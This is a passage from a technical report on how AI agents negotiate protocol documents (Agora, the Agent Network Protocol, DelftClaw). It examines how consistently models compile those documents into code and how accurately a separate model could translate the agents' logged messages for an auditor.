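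Marro and colleagues define a protocol document as a self-contained text with everything an agent needs to support the protocol. The weather document doesn't quite meet that standard. It doesn't specify whether the temperature is the day's maximum or average, or how to reply when a place is unknown. The sample request gives the location as "New York", but the tour agent later sends "London, UK". A language model would handle either format, but a routine that looks for exact matches in a list of cities might reject one of them.

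An agent calculates a protocol document's name from its text, rather than getting the name from a central body. It uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string. The same text always gives the same string, and changing a single letter almost certainly gives a different one. Every Agora message has a hash field that identifies its protocol document, a list of addresses where the receiver can download the document, and a body. The hash field is empty if the message is in English.

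A receiver that doesn't recognise the hash downloads the document, recalculates the hash and checks that the two match. It can then reject the protocol, have its model answer the request, or have the model write a routine for this and all later requests. The check proves that both agents have the same text, but not that both models interpret it the same way.

### The demonstration with 100 agents

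To test Agora on a larger scale, Marro and colleagues set up 85 assistant agents and 15 server agents, which offered services such as taxis, hotel rooms and food delivery. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 405B or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the assistants sent 1,000 randomly generated requests. Some requests led to further requests. For example, a restaurant agent that received an order requested a driver from a delivery service, which then requested information about the roads from a traffic agent.

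The agents counted their exchanges to decide when to switch from English to a protocol. After three exchanges with the same server about the same kind of task, an assistant looked for a suitable existing protocol document. If it found none, it kept using English until the fifth exchange and then negotiated a new one. A server asked for a negotiation after ten exchanges in English with any of the assistants. The agents stored finished documents in three shared databases.

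The 1,000 requests cost $7.67 in language model fees with Agora, compared with $36.23 when the agents used only English. English messages still made up 54% of the Agora cost, while checking whether an existing protocol was suitable made up 22%, writing routines 17%, and negotiation 6%. In the weather example, negotiating the protocol and writing both routines cost 4.3 cents, and an average exchange in English cost 2 cents, so the protocol paid for itself by the third request.

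Similar protocols for the same job sometimes emerged in different parts of the network. Agents could still communicate because the sender picked one protocol and its hash identified the right document for the receiver. However, anyone reading such a network's traffic may need several documents to understand one kind of request.

The demonstration measured costs and the number of calls to language models. Eight requests failed because Google's service did not respond, and Marro and colleagues don't report how many of the other answers were correct. They also didn't compare two routines written from the same document. This matters because Agora falls back on English only when a routine visibly fails, so it would keep using one that wrongly returned the temperature in Fahrenheit.

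### Negotiation in the Agent Network Protocol

The Agent Network Protocol, an open-source project, adds a joint test to the negotiation. In the process described in *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the first agent explains in plain language what it needs, what it will send and what it expects back, and proposes one or more protocols. The second agent can accept a proposal, refuse, or make its own, and this continues until they agree or give up. Each agent then has a model write code for the agreed protocol. Before using the code, the agents agree on some test data and test their two programs together.

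The joint test should reveal many cases in which the two programs disagree, but it would miss a mistake that both models made in the same way. It also covers only the two agents that took part. Agents can save and share the agreed protocol to avoid negotiating it again, so a third agent may write its own code from it months later. The white paper proposes this procedure but reports no experiment with it.

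*Framework for AI Agent Networks* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a later document based on the same protocol, leaves out negotiation. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper for the body that sets internet standards, and expired in April 2026. The draft allows agents to describe their services in ordinary prose but recommends a structured format such as JSON, so that different models interpret the same data consistently.

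### DelftClaw and its test vectors

*Self-Evolving Agent Communication Protocols* (Emilov, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, tested whether separate models implement the same description alike. Emilov had three Claude models turn protocol documents into code and compared how the programs behaved. The system, DelftClaw, is meant for agents that run on their owners' computers and contact each other directly. To change a protocol, one agent sends the others a new document, and each has a model write the code for it, a step Emilov calls compiling.

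The documents are in Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and tables. Each has sections for the protocol's identity, its messages, the data an agent must store between messages, errors, dependencies on other software, and test vectors. Sections for constants and periodic tasks are optional. A table gives the exact format of each message, and a paragraph of English explains what an agent must do when it receives one.

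The simplest of the four protocols, echo, has two messages. An agent that receives a request sends back the same text with an exclamation mark added. An agent that receives a response adds the text to a list. These are two of the document's four test vectors, slightly rearranged:

```
message          text    bytes
ECHO_REQUEST     hi      00026869
ECHO_RESPONSE    hi!     0003686921
```

Each byte is written as two hexadecimal digits. The first two bytes give the length of the text, and each remaining byte stands for one character: 68 is *h*, 69 is *i* and 21 is the exclamation mark.

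When an agent receives a document, it checks that the required sections are there and calculates the document's hash. A model then writes the code in a restricted subset of Python that has no access to files, the network or other programs. The agent then runs the test vectors. If any fails, it discards the code, and the agents go back to plain messages. Agora's documents can include examples for this testing but don't have to, and according to Emilov's comparison, the Agent Network Protocol includes none.

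The test vectors for echo check only how a program turns text into bytes. Each vector supplies the finished text of the message, so a program that didn't add the exclamation mark would still pass all four. The rule about the exclamation mark appears only in the prose, so Emilov tested separately whether the model had followed it.

Both Agora and DelftClaw use the hash function SHA-1, which is no longer secure. An attacker can make two different documents with the same SHA-1 hash and give one to each agent, and the agents would believe they had the same text. Emilov recommends a stronger function, such as SHA-256, for real use.

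### Compiling four fixed documents

In the first experiment, all the models worked from the same four documents. These covered echo, a small protocol called content, a payment protocol with four messages, and a file transfer protocol that has to reassemble a file from its parts and check the result. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each compiled every document ten times at each of three temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, for a total of 360 compilations.

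All 360 programs passed their test vectors. Emilov then ran each one in a small network, first through a normal exchange and then with difficult inputs, and compared its stored data with that of a hand-written program for the same protocol. Every program followed the document's rules for handling messages, including those about order, duplicates and damaged files. Temperature made no difference, and Haiku, the cheapest of the three models, did as well as Opus.

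The programs often stored their data differently from the hand-written program, using different internal names or adding details. The stored data always matched byte for byte in echo, but in the other three protocols the share of exact matches ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the protocol and the model. Emilov regards the differences as harmless because an agent never sends these data to others, but they would cause problems in any feature that copies the data between agents.

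This is a strong result, though some of the programs were less independent than one might assume from the number 360. Emilov reports that between 3% and 70% of the pairs of programs compiled from the same document had different source code, depending on the protocol and the temperature. In the most uniform case, about 97% of the pairs were identical character for character, so they were bound to behave alike. The case where 70% differed is better evidence that a document can lead to the same behaviour through different code.

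Emilov also argues that the percentages have no sampling error because they cover every compilation in the experiment. That is true only of the experiment itself. For a given model and protocol, 30 successes out of 30 are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10% in future compilations. Pooling all 360 compilations would put the rate below about 1%, if they can be treated as independent.

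### Compiling documents that models wrote

In the second experiment, models wrote the documents instead of using fixed ones. A model either designed its own version of one of the four protocols or extended a basic version, and wrote the document in a single attempt. This produced 720 documents. The model that wrote a document compiled it twice, and one of the other two models compiled it once, for a total of 2,160 compilations.

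Between 84% and 89% of these compilations produced a program that ran and passed the document's own test vectors. Emilov then compared the programs in pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs that behaved alike and the percentage that also stored exactly the same data.

| What matched, and who compiled | Echo | Content | Payment | File transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, one model twice | 96 | 86 | 92 | 79 |
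| Behaviour, two models | 84 | 76 | 92 | 24 |
| Stored data, one model twice | 57 | 82 | 49 | 61 |
| Stored data, two models | 41 | 74 | 49 | 18 |

When the same model compiled a document twice, the two programs behaved alike in 79% to 96% of cases. Emilov concludes that a community of agents is safe if they all use the same model. That seems too optimistic for file transfer, where about one in five such pairs behaved differently.

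When two different models compiled the document, agreement on file transfer fell to 24%. That figure rests on up to 360 comparisons, too many for chance to explain the fall. The model-written documents must have been harder to follow than the fixed document, from which all three models implemented file transfer without a mistake. Either the protocols were more complicated or the text left more open to interpretation.

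The second explanation would also account for the gap between 79% and 24%. If a document doesn't specify what to do when part of a file arrives twice, each model has to choose. Two copies of the same model will often make the same choice, so their programs agree even though the document didn't require it, but a different model may choose differently. Agreement between copies of one model can come partly from shared tendencies, so agreement between different models is a better test of the document.

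Programs written by people also behave differently where a specification leaves behavior undefined. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) compared two implementations of mobile network software and confirmed 60 groups of cases, across six protocols, in which they behaved differently at an underspecified point. In one group, when a message named a data session that was no longer active, one implementation released a session and the other disconnected the device.

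The agreement rates for model-written documents also need lowering to account for failed programs, because Emilov scored behaviour only for programs that had passed their test vectors. All the programs compiled from the fixed documents passed, but about 13% of the compilations of model-written documents failed. If the pairwise scores leave these out, and file transfer failed about as often as the average, the chance that two copies of one model both produce a working program and behave alike is not 79% but roughly 60% if the copies fail independently, and up to 69% if they always fail together.

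All three models are closely related members of the Claude family, so models from different companies might agree less often. Claude Opus 4.7 also helped design the document format and write the experiment's code, so the format may suit Claude models particularly well.

Emilov wrote both the reference programs and the scenarios used to test them, and he points out that the scenarios could reveal only the kinds of disagreement he had thought of. The tests also involved only two or three agents at a time. Small differences that are harmless between two programs could matter more in a large network, where a message passes through many programs.

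### Whether models write consistent descriptions

Even before anyone else reads a document, its parts may contradict each other, or they may be consistent but not match what the agents meant. Contradictions are easier to detect, and Emilov's compilation rates roughly indicate how common they are. Every compilation of the fixed documents passed its test vectors, while 11% to 16% of those from model-written documents failed. The same models wrote the code in both experiments, so the fault probably lay mostly in the documents. For example, no correct program can pass a test vector that gives the length of 'hi!' as `0002`.

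A model could probably repair many of these errors if it ran the test vectors and revised the document before sending it, but in the experiment it had only one attempt. Revision is less likely to help with the second kind of fault. A model that has misunderstood a requirement will tend to repeat the mistake in both the rules and the examples, so the examples will pass.

Work on invented languages tests whether models can keep to a set of rules at all. Taguchi and Sproat (2025), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, built a system in which a language model constructs a language in stages. The model begins with the sounds, then develops the grammar, vocabulary and spelling, and finally writes a grammar handbook. One resulting language, Thrlangai, has Welsh-like sounds, puts the object before the subject, and marks the subject of a sentence like 'The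 cat caught the fish' with a special word.

Taguchi and Sproat tested the grammar stage on 45 English sentences and nine sets of grammatical features. Eight sets imitated real languages such as Turkish, Fijian and Welsh, and the ninth was deliberately unusual. The model had to rearrange each sentence and add the right grammatical labels, without translating the words. For a language that puts the verb first, 'the cat caught the fish' should become 'caught the cat the fish'. A trained linguist wrote the correct answers for all 405 pairings of sentence and feature set.

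In early trials, Taguchi and Sproat gave the models all the rules at once. The models struggled to follow them, probably because the prompts were too long and complicated, so Taguchi and Sproat switched to giving them one feature at a time. The model might first change the word order, then add case markers to the result, then mark the tense. Performance still differed greatly between models, and common grammatical patterns were easier than rare ones.

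Word order had made almost no difference when GPT-5 translated with a complete synchronous grammar. The two results don't necessarily conflict. A synchronous grammar states every rule in full, whereas here the model received only a specification of the features and had to work out the details for each sentence, so it could fall back on the most familiar patterns.

If the same tendency affects protocols, a model that writes a document for an unusual protocol may revert to the usual conventions in some sections but not others. This is speculation, since nobody seems to have tested it. Taguchi and Sproat's scores measure the transformed sentences, not whether the finished handbook agrees with the language it describes, which would be the closest parallel to a protocol document. The jury of the 2026 linguistics olympiad did examine models' written explanations, and found that even the best systems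 sometimes described the same feature inconsistently within one problem.

These findings suggest that agents writing their own protocol documents could build up long ones in steps, run the examples before sending a document, and test it by having a different model compile it. If the two models' programs behave differently, the document probably leaves something unspecified. DelftClaw could run this test with its existing tools, although Emilov used the comparison only to measure agreement, not to improve the documents.

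### Implementing a protocol and explaining its messages

To implement a protocol, a program must produce the right bytes and take the right actions, but it doesn't have to state what the messages mean. Someone who wants to know what two agents are discussing needs that meaning stated correctly in plain language.

Suppose a protocol document contains only this rule: on receiving message 4 with the numbers *a* and *b*, subtract *b* from the balance of account *a*. Every model could write the same correct program from it. But the message might record a purchase, a fine or a charitable donation, and nothing in the rule shows which. The agents can cooperate without that information as long as each balance is correct, so testing their programs would not reveal that it is missing.

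Agents can interpret even familiar words in a message differently. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) gives the example of "switch", which can mean a network device, an electrical component or a change of strategy. According to the paper, current agent protocols can check that a message has the right form, but have no way to establish which sense of the word applies.

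The DelftClaw results are still relevant to explaining messages, because a model has to understand much of a document's prose to write code that handles duplicates and damaged files correctly. A model that can do this can probably also describe those steps in English. But Emilov compared stored data and never asked a model to put a message into words. The test vectors in the echo document pair a text with its bytes, and the example in the weather document pairs a request with its reply. To check a translation, a document would also need an example that pairs a message with a correct statement of its meaning.

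The agents may never produce such a statement. Once both sides of an Agora exchange have working routines, language models no longer read the messages, and the protocol document is the only English account of them.

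## What a separate model needs in order to translate the traffic

Suppose two companies' agents have been trading using a protocol they negotiated, and an auditor wants to know what they agreed to. The auditor gives a model the protocol document and a log of the messages, and asks it to translate each message into English. This model is a separate translator, meaning it took no part in the negotiation and cannot question the agents. A translation is correct if it states everything the sender meant and nothing more.

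### Four messages in an invented protocol

A café's agent buys flour from a mill's agent. Their protocol document reads:

```
Parties       C = café, M = mill
ORD i n d s   C orders n sacks of item i for delivery on day d.
              Each sack holds s kilograms. s may be left out.
CUT b n       M can supply only n sacks of the order b messages back.
Items         w = white flour, r = rye flour.
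              The parties may agree on more items.
Days          Month and day as four digits. The year is 2026.
```

The log contains four messages:

```
C  ORD w 12 1104 25
C  ORD r 5 1106
M  CUT 2 4
C  ORD k 6 1109 25
```

| Message | What the document and log establish | What the sender meant | Record that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ORD w 12 1104 25` | 12 sacks of white flour, 25 kg each, for 4 November 2026 | The same | None needed |
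| `ORD r 5 1106` | 5 sacks of rye flour, size unknown, for 6 November | 5 sacks of 20 kg | A line giving the default size |
| `CUT 2 4` | The mill can supply only 4 sacks of some order, probably the white flour | 4 of the 12 sacks of white flour | A permanent number for each order |
| `ORD k 6 1109 25` | 6 sacks of an item called k, 25 kg each, for 9 November | 6 sacks of spelt | A dated entry for k |

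The order for white flour uses only symbols that the document defines, so any careful reader should translate it the same way.

The rye order leaves out the sack size. While negotiating in English, the agents agreed that a missing size means 20 kg, and both their programs apply that rule, but nobody added it to the document. A translator could correctly write that the size is unknown, or it could copy the 25 from the line above and report 125 kg of flour instead of 100.

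To translate the mill's reply, the model has to count messages exactly as the agents did. If the network delivered the rye order twice and the log kept both copies, counting back two messages leads to the rye order. The model would then translate the reply to mean that the mill can supply only 4 of the 5 sacks of rye, which is as plausible as the correct translation. A complete log doesn't prevent this error, because the document doesn't specify whether to count repeated copies.

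The agents agreed on the code k a week after writing the document, in an English message that is not in the log. A translator should report that k is undefined. But models rarely abstained on damaged linguistic puzzles, so it might well guess kamut, a kind of wheat whose name begins with k. Even in Agora or DelftClaw, the document's hash would not reveal the new code, because the document's text did not change.

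The café gets the right flour in all of these cases. The agents therefore have no reason of their own to improve the document.

### Ambiguity in human-written standards

No published study seems to have measured how well a separate model translates recorded traffic from a negotiated protocol. The closest evidence comes from RFCs (Requests for Comments), the documents that define most internet protocols. Engineers who have never met use them to write programs that have to work together. Marro and colleagues consider most RFCs suitable as protocol documents for agents. RFCs are usually much longer than anything two agents would negotiate, but experts review them far more carefully.

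In *Semi-Automated Protocol Disambiguation and Code Generation* (2020), Yen, Lévai and colleagues examined how 39 graduate students implemented ICMP, the simple protocol behind the network tool ping. The students worked from the 1981 standard and related RFCs. Ping correctly read the replies from 24 of their programs. One program did not compile, and the other 14 had errors in areas such as message headers, byte order and the checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damaged data.

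Some of these were probably ordinary programming mistakes, but the checksum errors are easy to trace to the text. The standard specifies where in the message the calculation starts but not where it ends. The students interpreted this in seven ways. Some calculated the checksum over the header and the data, some over only part of the header, and some over a fixed number of bytes.

Yen and colleagues also built SAGE, a system that turns the sentences of a standard into program code. It uses a rule-based parser, not a language model, and flags any sentence for which it finds no meaning or more than one. Of 87 passages in the ICMP standard, five remained unclear after SAGE's automatic checks. Testing the generated code exposed six more that left out part of the required behaviour. These 11 passages are about 13% of the total, but many repeat the same wording, so there were only four distinct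 problems. After people rewrote the sentences, the generated code worked with the standard tools ping and traceroute.

All six incomplete passages state that an identifier "may be zero" without specifying whether the sender or the receiver may set it to zero. As with the missing sack size, a writer who knows the answer can easily overlook the gap.

Unlike the students, a translator can see real messages, so it could calculate the checksum in all seven ways and keep the one that matches the log. This works only when the log contains relevant evidence, and the four flour messages don't show the size of a rye sack.

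Sometimes the missing information is elsewhere in the document. In the standard for NTP, which synchronises computer clocks, one rule joins two modes with "and". Yen and colleagues found that this "and" means "or", which is clear only from a separate section. A translator given only the excerpt containing that rule would probably misread it.

References to earlier messages can be misread in standards too. *RFCLLM* (Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) describes a rule in the standard for SCTP, a protocol for carrying data between two computers, that requires a computer to answer with "the same parameters" it sent earlier. The two sides use a pair of security tags in opposite roles, so a reasonable reader can pick the wrong tag. A program built on that reading would let an attacker take over the connection.

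### How accurately models read message formats

In *Validating Network Protocol Parsers with Traceable RFC Document Interpretation*, Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to extract message formats from the standards for nine protocols. Their system splits each standard into sections, extracts a format from each, and combines the results. It then tests existing software with messages based on the combined format. When the software's behavior doesn't match the format, the model rechecks the format against the relevant section and corrects any errors.

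The table compares the results with formats that two of the researchers wrote by hand. Precision is the percentage of extracted items that are correct, and recall is the percentage of the correct items that the system found. The last column gives recall without the splitting or the corrections.

| Part of the format | Precision | Recall | Recall without splitting or corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
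| Message types | 100 | 100 | 71 |
| Field names | 99 | 95 | 54 |
| Field types and sizes | 94 | 91 | 37 |
| Rules about a single field | 98 | 82 | 26 |
| Rules linking several fields | 73 | 44 | 0 |

Models can list the messages and fields in a standard quite reliably if they work through it section by section. Rules that link fields are much harder to find, and the system found only 11 of the 25. Such a rule might be that one field gives the length of the next, and a translator that missed it could misread the rest of the message.

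A separate translator would have no access to the agents' programs, so it couldn't send them test messages as this system did. Without the corrections from those tests, the system's recall for rules about a single field fell from 82% to 68%. The translator could still check whether every logged message fits its version of the format. This would reveal rules that are too strict but not rules that are missing, because ordinary traffic contains few forbidden messages.

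A translator that understands the protocol document perfectly can still misreport what an agent did, because the agent's program may not follow the document. Zheng and colleagues found 69 bugs in the software they tested, and its developers had confirmed 36 of them. Most were programs accepting messages that the standard forbids or rejecting messages that it allows.

### How accurately models follow the order of an exchange

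The meaning of a message can also depend on what came before it. Engineers describe this with a state machine, which lists the possible states of an exchange and the events that move it from one state to another. In the flour protocol, an order might be open, reduced or delivered, and `CUT` would make sense only while the order is open.

In *PSMBENCH*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025) had nine models extract state machines from the standards for 14 protocols. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 0.715 for states but only 0.378 for the transitions between them.

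The models may have done somewhat better than this, because the reference answers also contain errors. In *RFC2TLA+*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several reference answers with the standards. The one for TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, leaves out a transition that the standard describes. The one for NNTP, a protocol for newsgroups, puts commands in a fixed order that the standard doesn't require.

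The extraction method also matters a good deal. *Automated Extraction of Protocol State Machines from 3GPP Specifications with Domain-Informed Prompts* (2025) reports an F1 of up to 0.91 for transitions in mobile network standards. The prompts included expert knowledge, and the system combined several models' answers. The study used three other protocols and its own reference answers, so the gap between 0.38 and 0.91 doesn't exactly measure the method's benefit.

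Ding and colleagues had a model build each state machine in small steps, and a program checked every step before accepting it. This produced a usable result in 36 of 42 runs on 14 standards. They then planted 84 faults, such as both sides waiting forever, and the system detected 69. Since a model may remember published standards, they also invented three new ones, and the system detected 16 of the 18 faults planted in them. That is a small sample, and it tests fault detection rather than translation, but the success evidently didn't depend on already knowing the protocol.

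Chen and colleagues came closest to testing what a translator does with each new message. They gave eight models a state and an event, and asked for the next state and the resulting actions. The models averaged 0.95 when the prompt contained a clean table of all the transitions, and 0.52 when it contained the relevant passages of the standard, picked by an expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model overall, scored 0.95 with the table, 0.59 with the expert's passages, 0.49 with passages picked by another model, and 0.48 with neither the table nor any passages.

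The real gap between table and prose is probably smaller than the gap in these scores. The correct answers came from the table, so a model that had the table could copy their wording, while a model working from prose had to phrase the answer itself. One of the two scoring methods often marked correct paraphrases as wrong. However, the model scored 0.48 with no description, using what it already knew about these protocols. It would have no such knowledge of a protocol that two agents had just negotiated.

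If a log begins partway through an exchange, the translator also has to work out what state the exchange was in. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving models an event and the state that followed, and asking for the possible earlier states. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 with the table and 0.55 with the expert's passages. Logs that start with the first message or record the current state at regular intervals avoid this problem.

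### Accuracy over a whole log

None of these error rates applies directly to a negotiated protocol, so the following figures are only illustrative. They assume that a translator is equally likely to get each message right, and that an error in one message doesn't make an error in another more likely.

A translator that gets each message right with probability *p* gets all *n* messages in a log right with probability *p* to the power *n*. At 99% accuracy, the chance of translating a 200-message log without error is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The log will contain two errors on average, and these may read as fluently as the correct translations, as happened when GPT-4 decoded ciphers. For a 95% chance of getting the whole log right, the translator could make only about one error in 3,900 messages.

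Real errors will tend to cluster, since a translator that takes k to mean kamut will probably do so every time. Clustering leaves more logs free of errors but makes the others worse. In the extreme case, a translator that is right on 99% of messages could get every message wrong in one log out of a hundred and none wrong in the other 99.

Testing the translator on a few messages can't rule out a high error rate. If it passes all of *n* randomly chosen tests, the highest error rate *e* compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05.

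| Tests passed without a failure | Highest error rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 11,700 | 0.026%, or one in 3,900 |

The four fixed DelftClaw documents have only four or eight test vectors each, and even these counts overstate how well the documents are tested, because the formula requires tests drawn at random from the traffic. Whoever writes a document picks examples that come to mind. If the mill's agent had forgotten that the sack size needs a default, it probably wouldn't have written a test for a message that omits the size.

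Test vectors inside the document are also a weak test because the model reads the correct answers first. It could pass by making its program fit those few examples. A better test would use examples the model hasn't seen.

Examples chosen by hand are still useful for rare messages, because a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of missing a message type that occurs once in a thousand messages. An auditor would therefore want both a random sample to estimate the error rate and at least one example of every message type and optional field.

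Someone also has to supply correct answers to check the translations against. For a random sample of messages, the sending agent could record what it means in plain English before encoding the message, and the translator would not see these statements. A statement written afterwards by decoding the message would be less useful, because it could contain the same misreading as the translation. Researchers could also use these records to run the missing study of separate translators.

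### Reading each message or writing a decoder

The translator can either reread the document for every message or read it once and write a decoder, a program that turns each message into a sentence.

A model that reads afresh may treat the same gap differently each time. It might report an unknown sack size for one rye order and 25 kg for the next. Translating the log twice and comparing the results would reveal such differences, but it would miss a guess that the model makes every time. Checking with a different model works better, as it did for compiled protocol documents.

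A decoder applies the same interpretation throughout. If it wrongly fills in 25 kg, it does so for every rye order without a size, and a person can correct the whole log by finding and fixing the line of code responsible. A few tests of each rule can therefore reveal more about a decoder than about a model whose errors are scattered, although a decoder can still fail on an untested combination of fields.

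The decoder is also better at counting back through a long log, if it follows the right rule about repeated copies. When it reaches an undefined symbol such as k, it can stop or print "unknown item", but it has to be written to do so. A carelessly written one might skip the symbol or treat every unknown item as white flour.

Having a model read the messages afresh works better than using a decoder when the messages contain ordinary language or the protocol changes. If the log included the English message that defined k, a model could use the definition immediately, while a decoder would need an update. Marro and colleagues, however, expect fixed routines to make fewer errors than models that communicate in natural language.

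For most logs, combining a decoder with a model is probably best. The decoder extracts the fields and marks everything the document doesn't define. The model then puts the fields into English and examines the marked messages. The translator for Owens Valley Paiute divided the work in a similar way. The results of Chen and colleagues also support this approach, since writing a decoder makes the model turn prose into explicit rules once, and someone can check them before they are used.

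As with a deciphered message, a second program can re-encode each translation and compare the result with the log. If the translation of the rye order includes 25 kg, re-encoding it gives `ORD r 5 1106 25` instead of `ORD r 5 1106`, so the auditor can see that the translator added something. The check would not catch a `CUT` assigned to the wrong order, because counting the repeated copy in both translation and re-encoding would produce `CUT 2 4` again.
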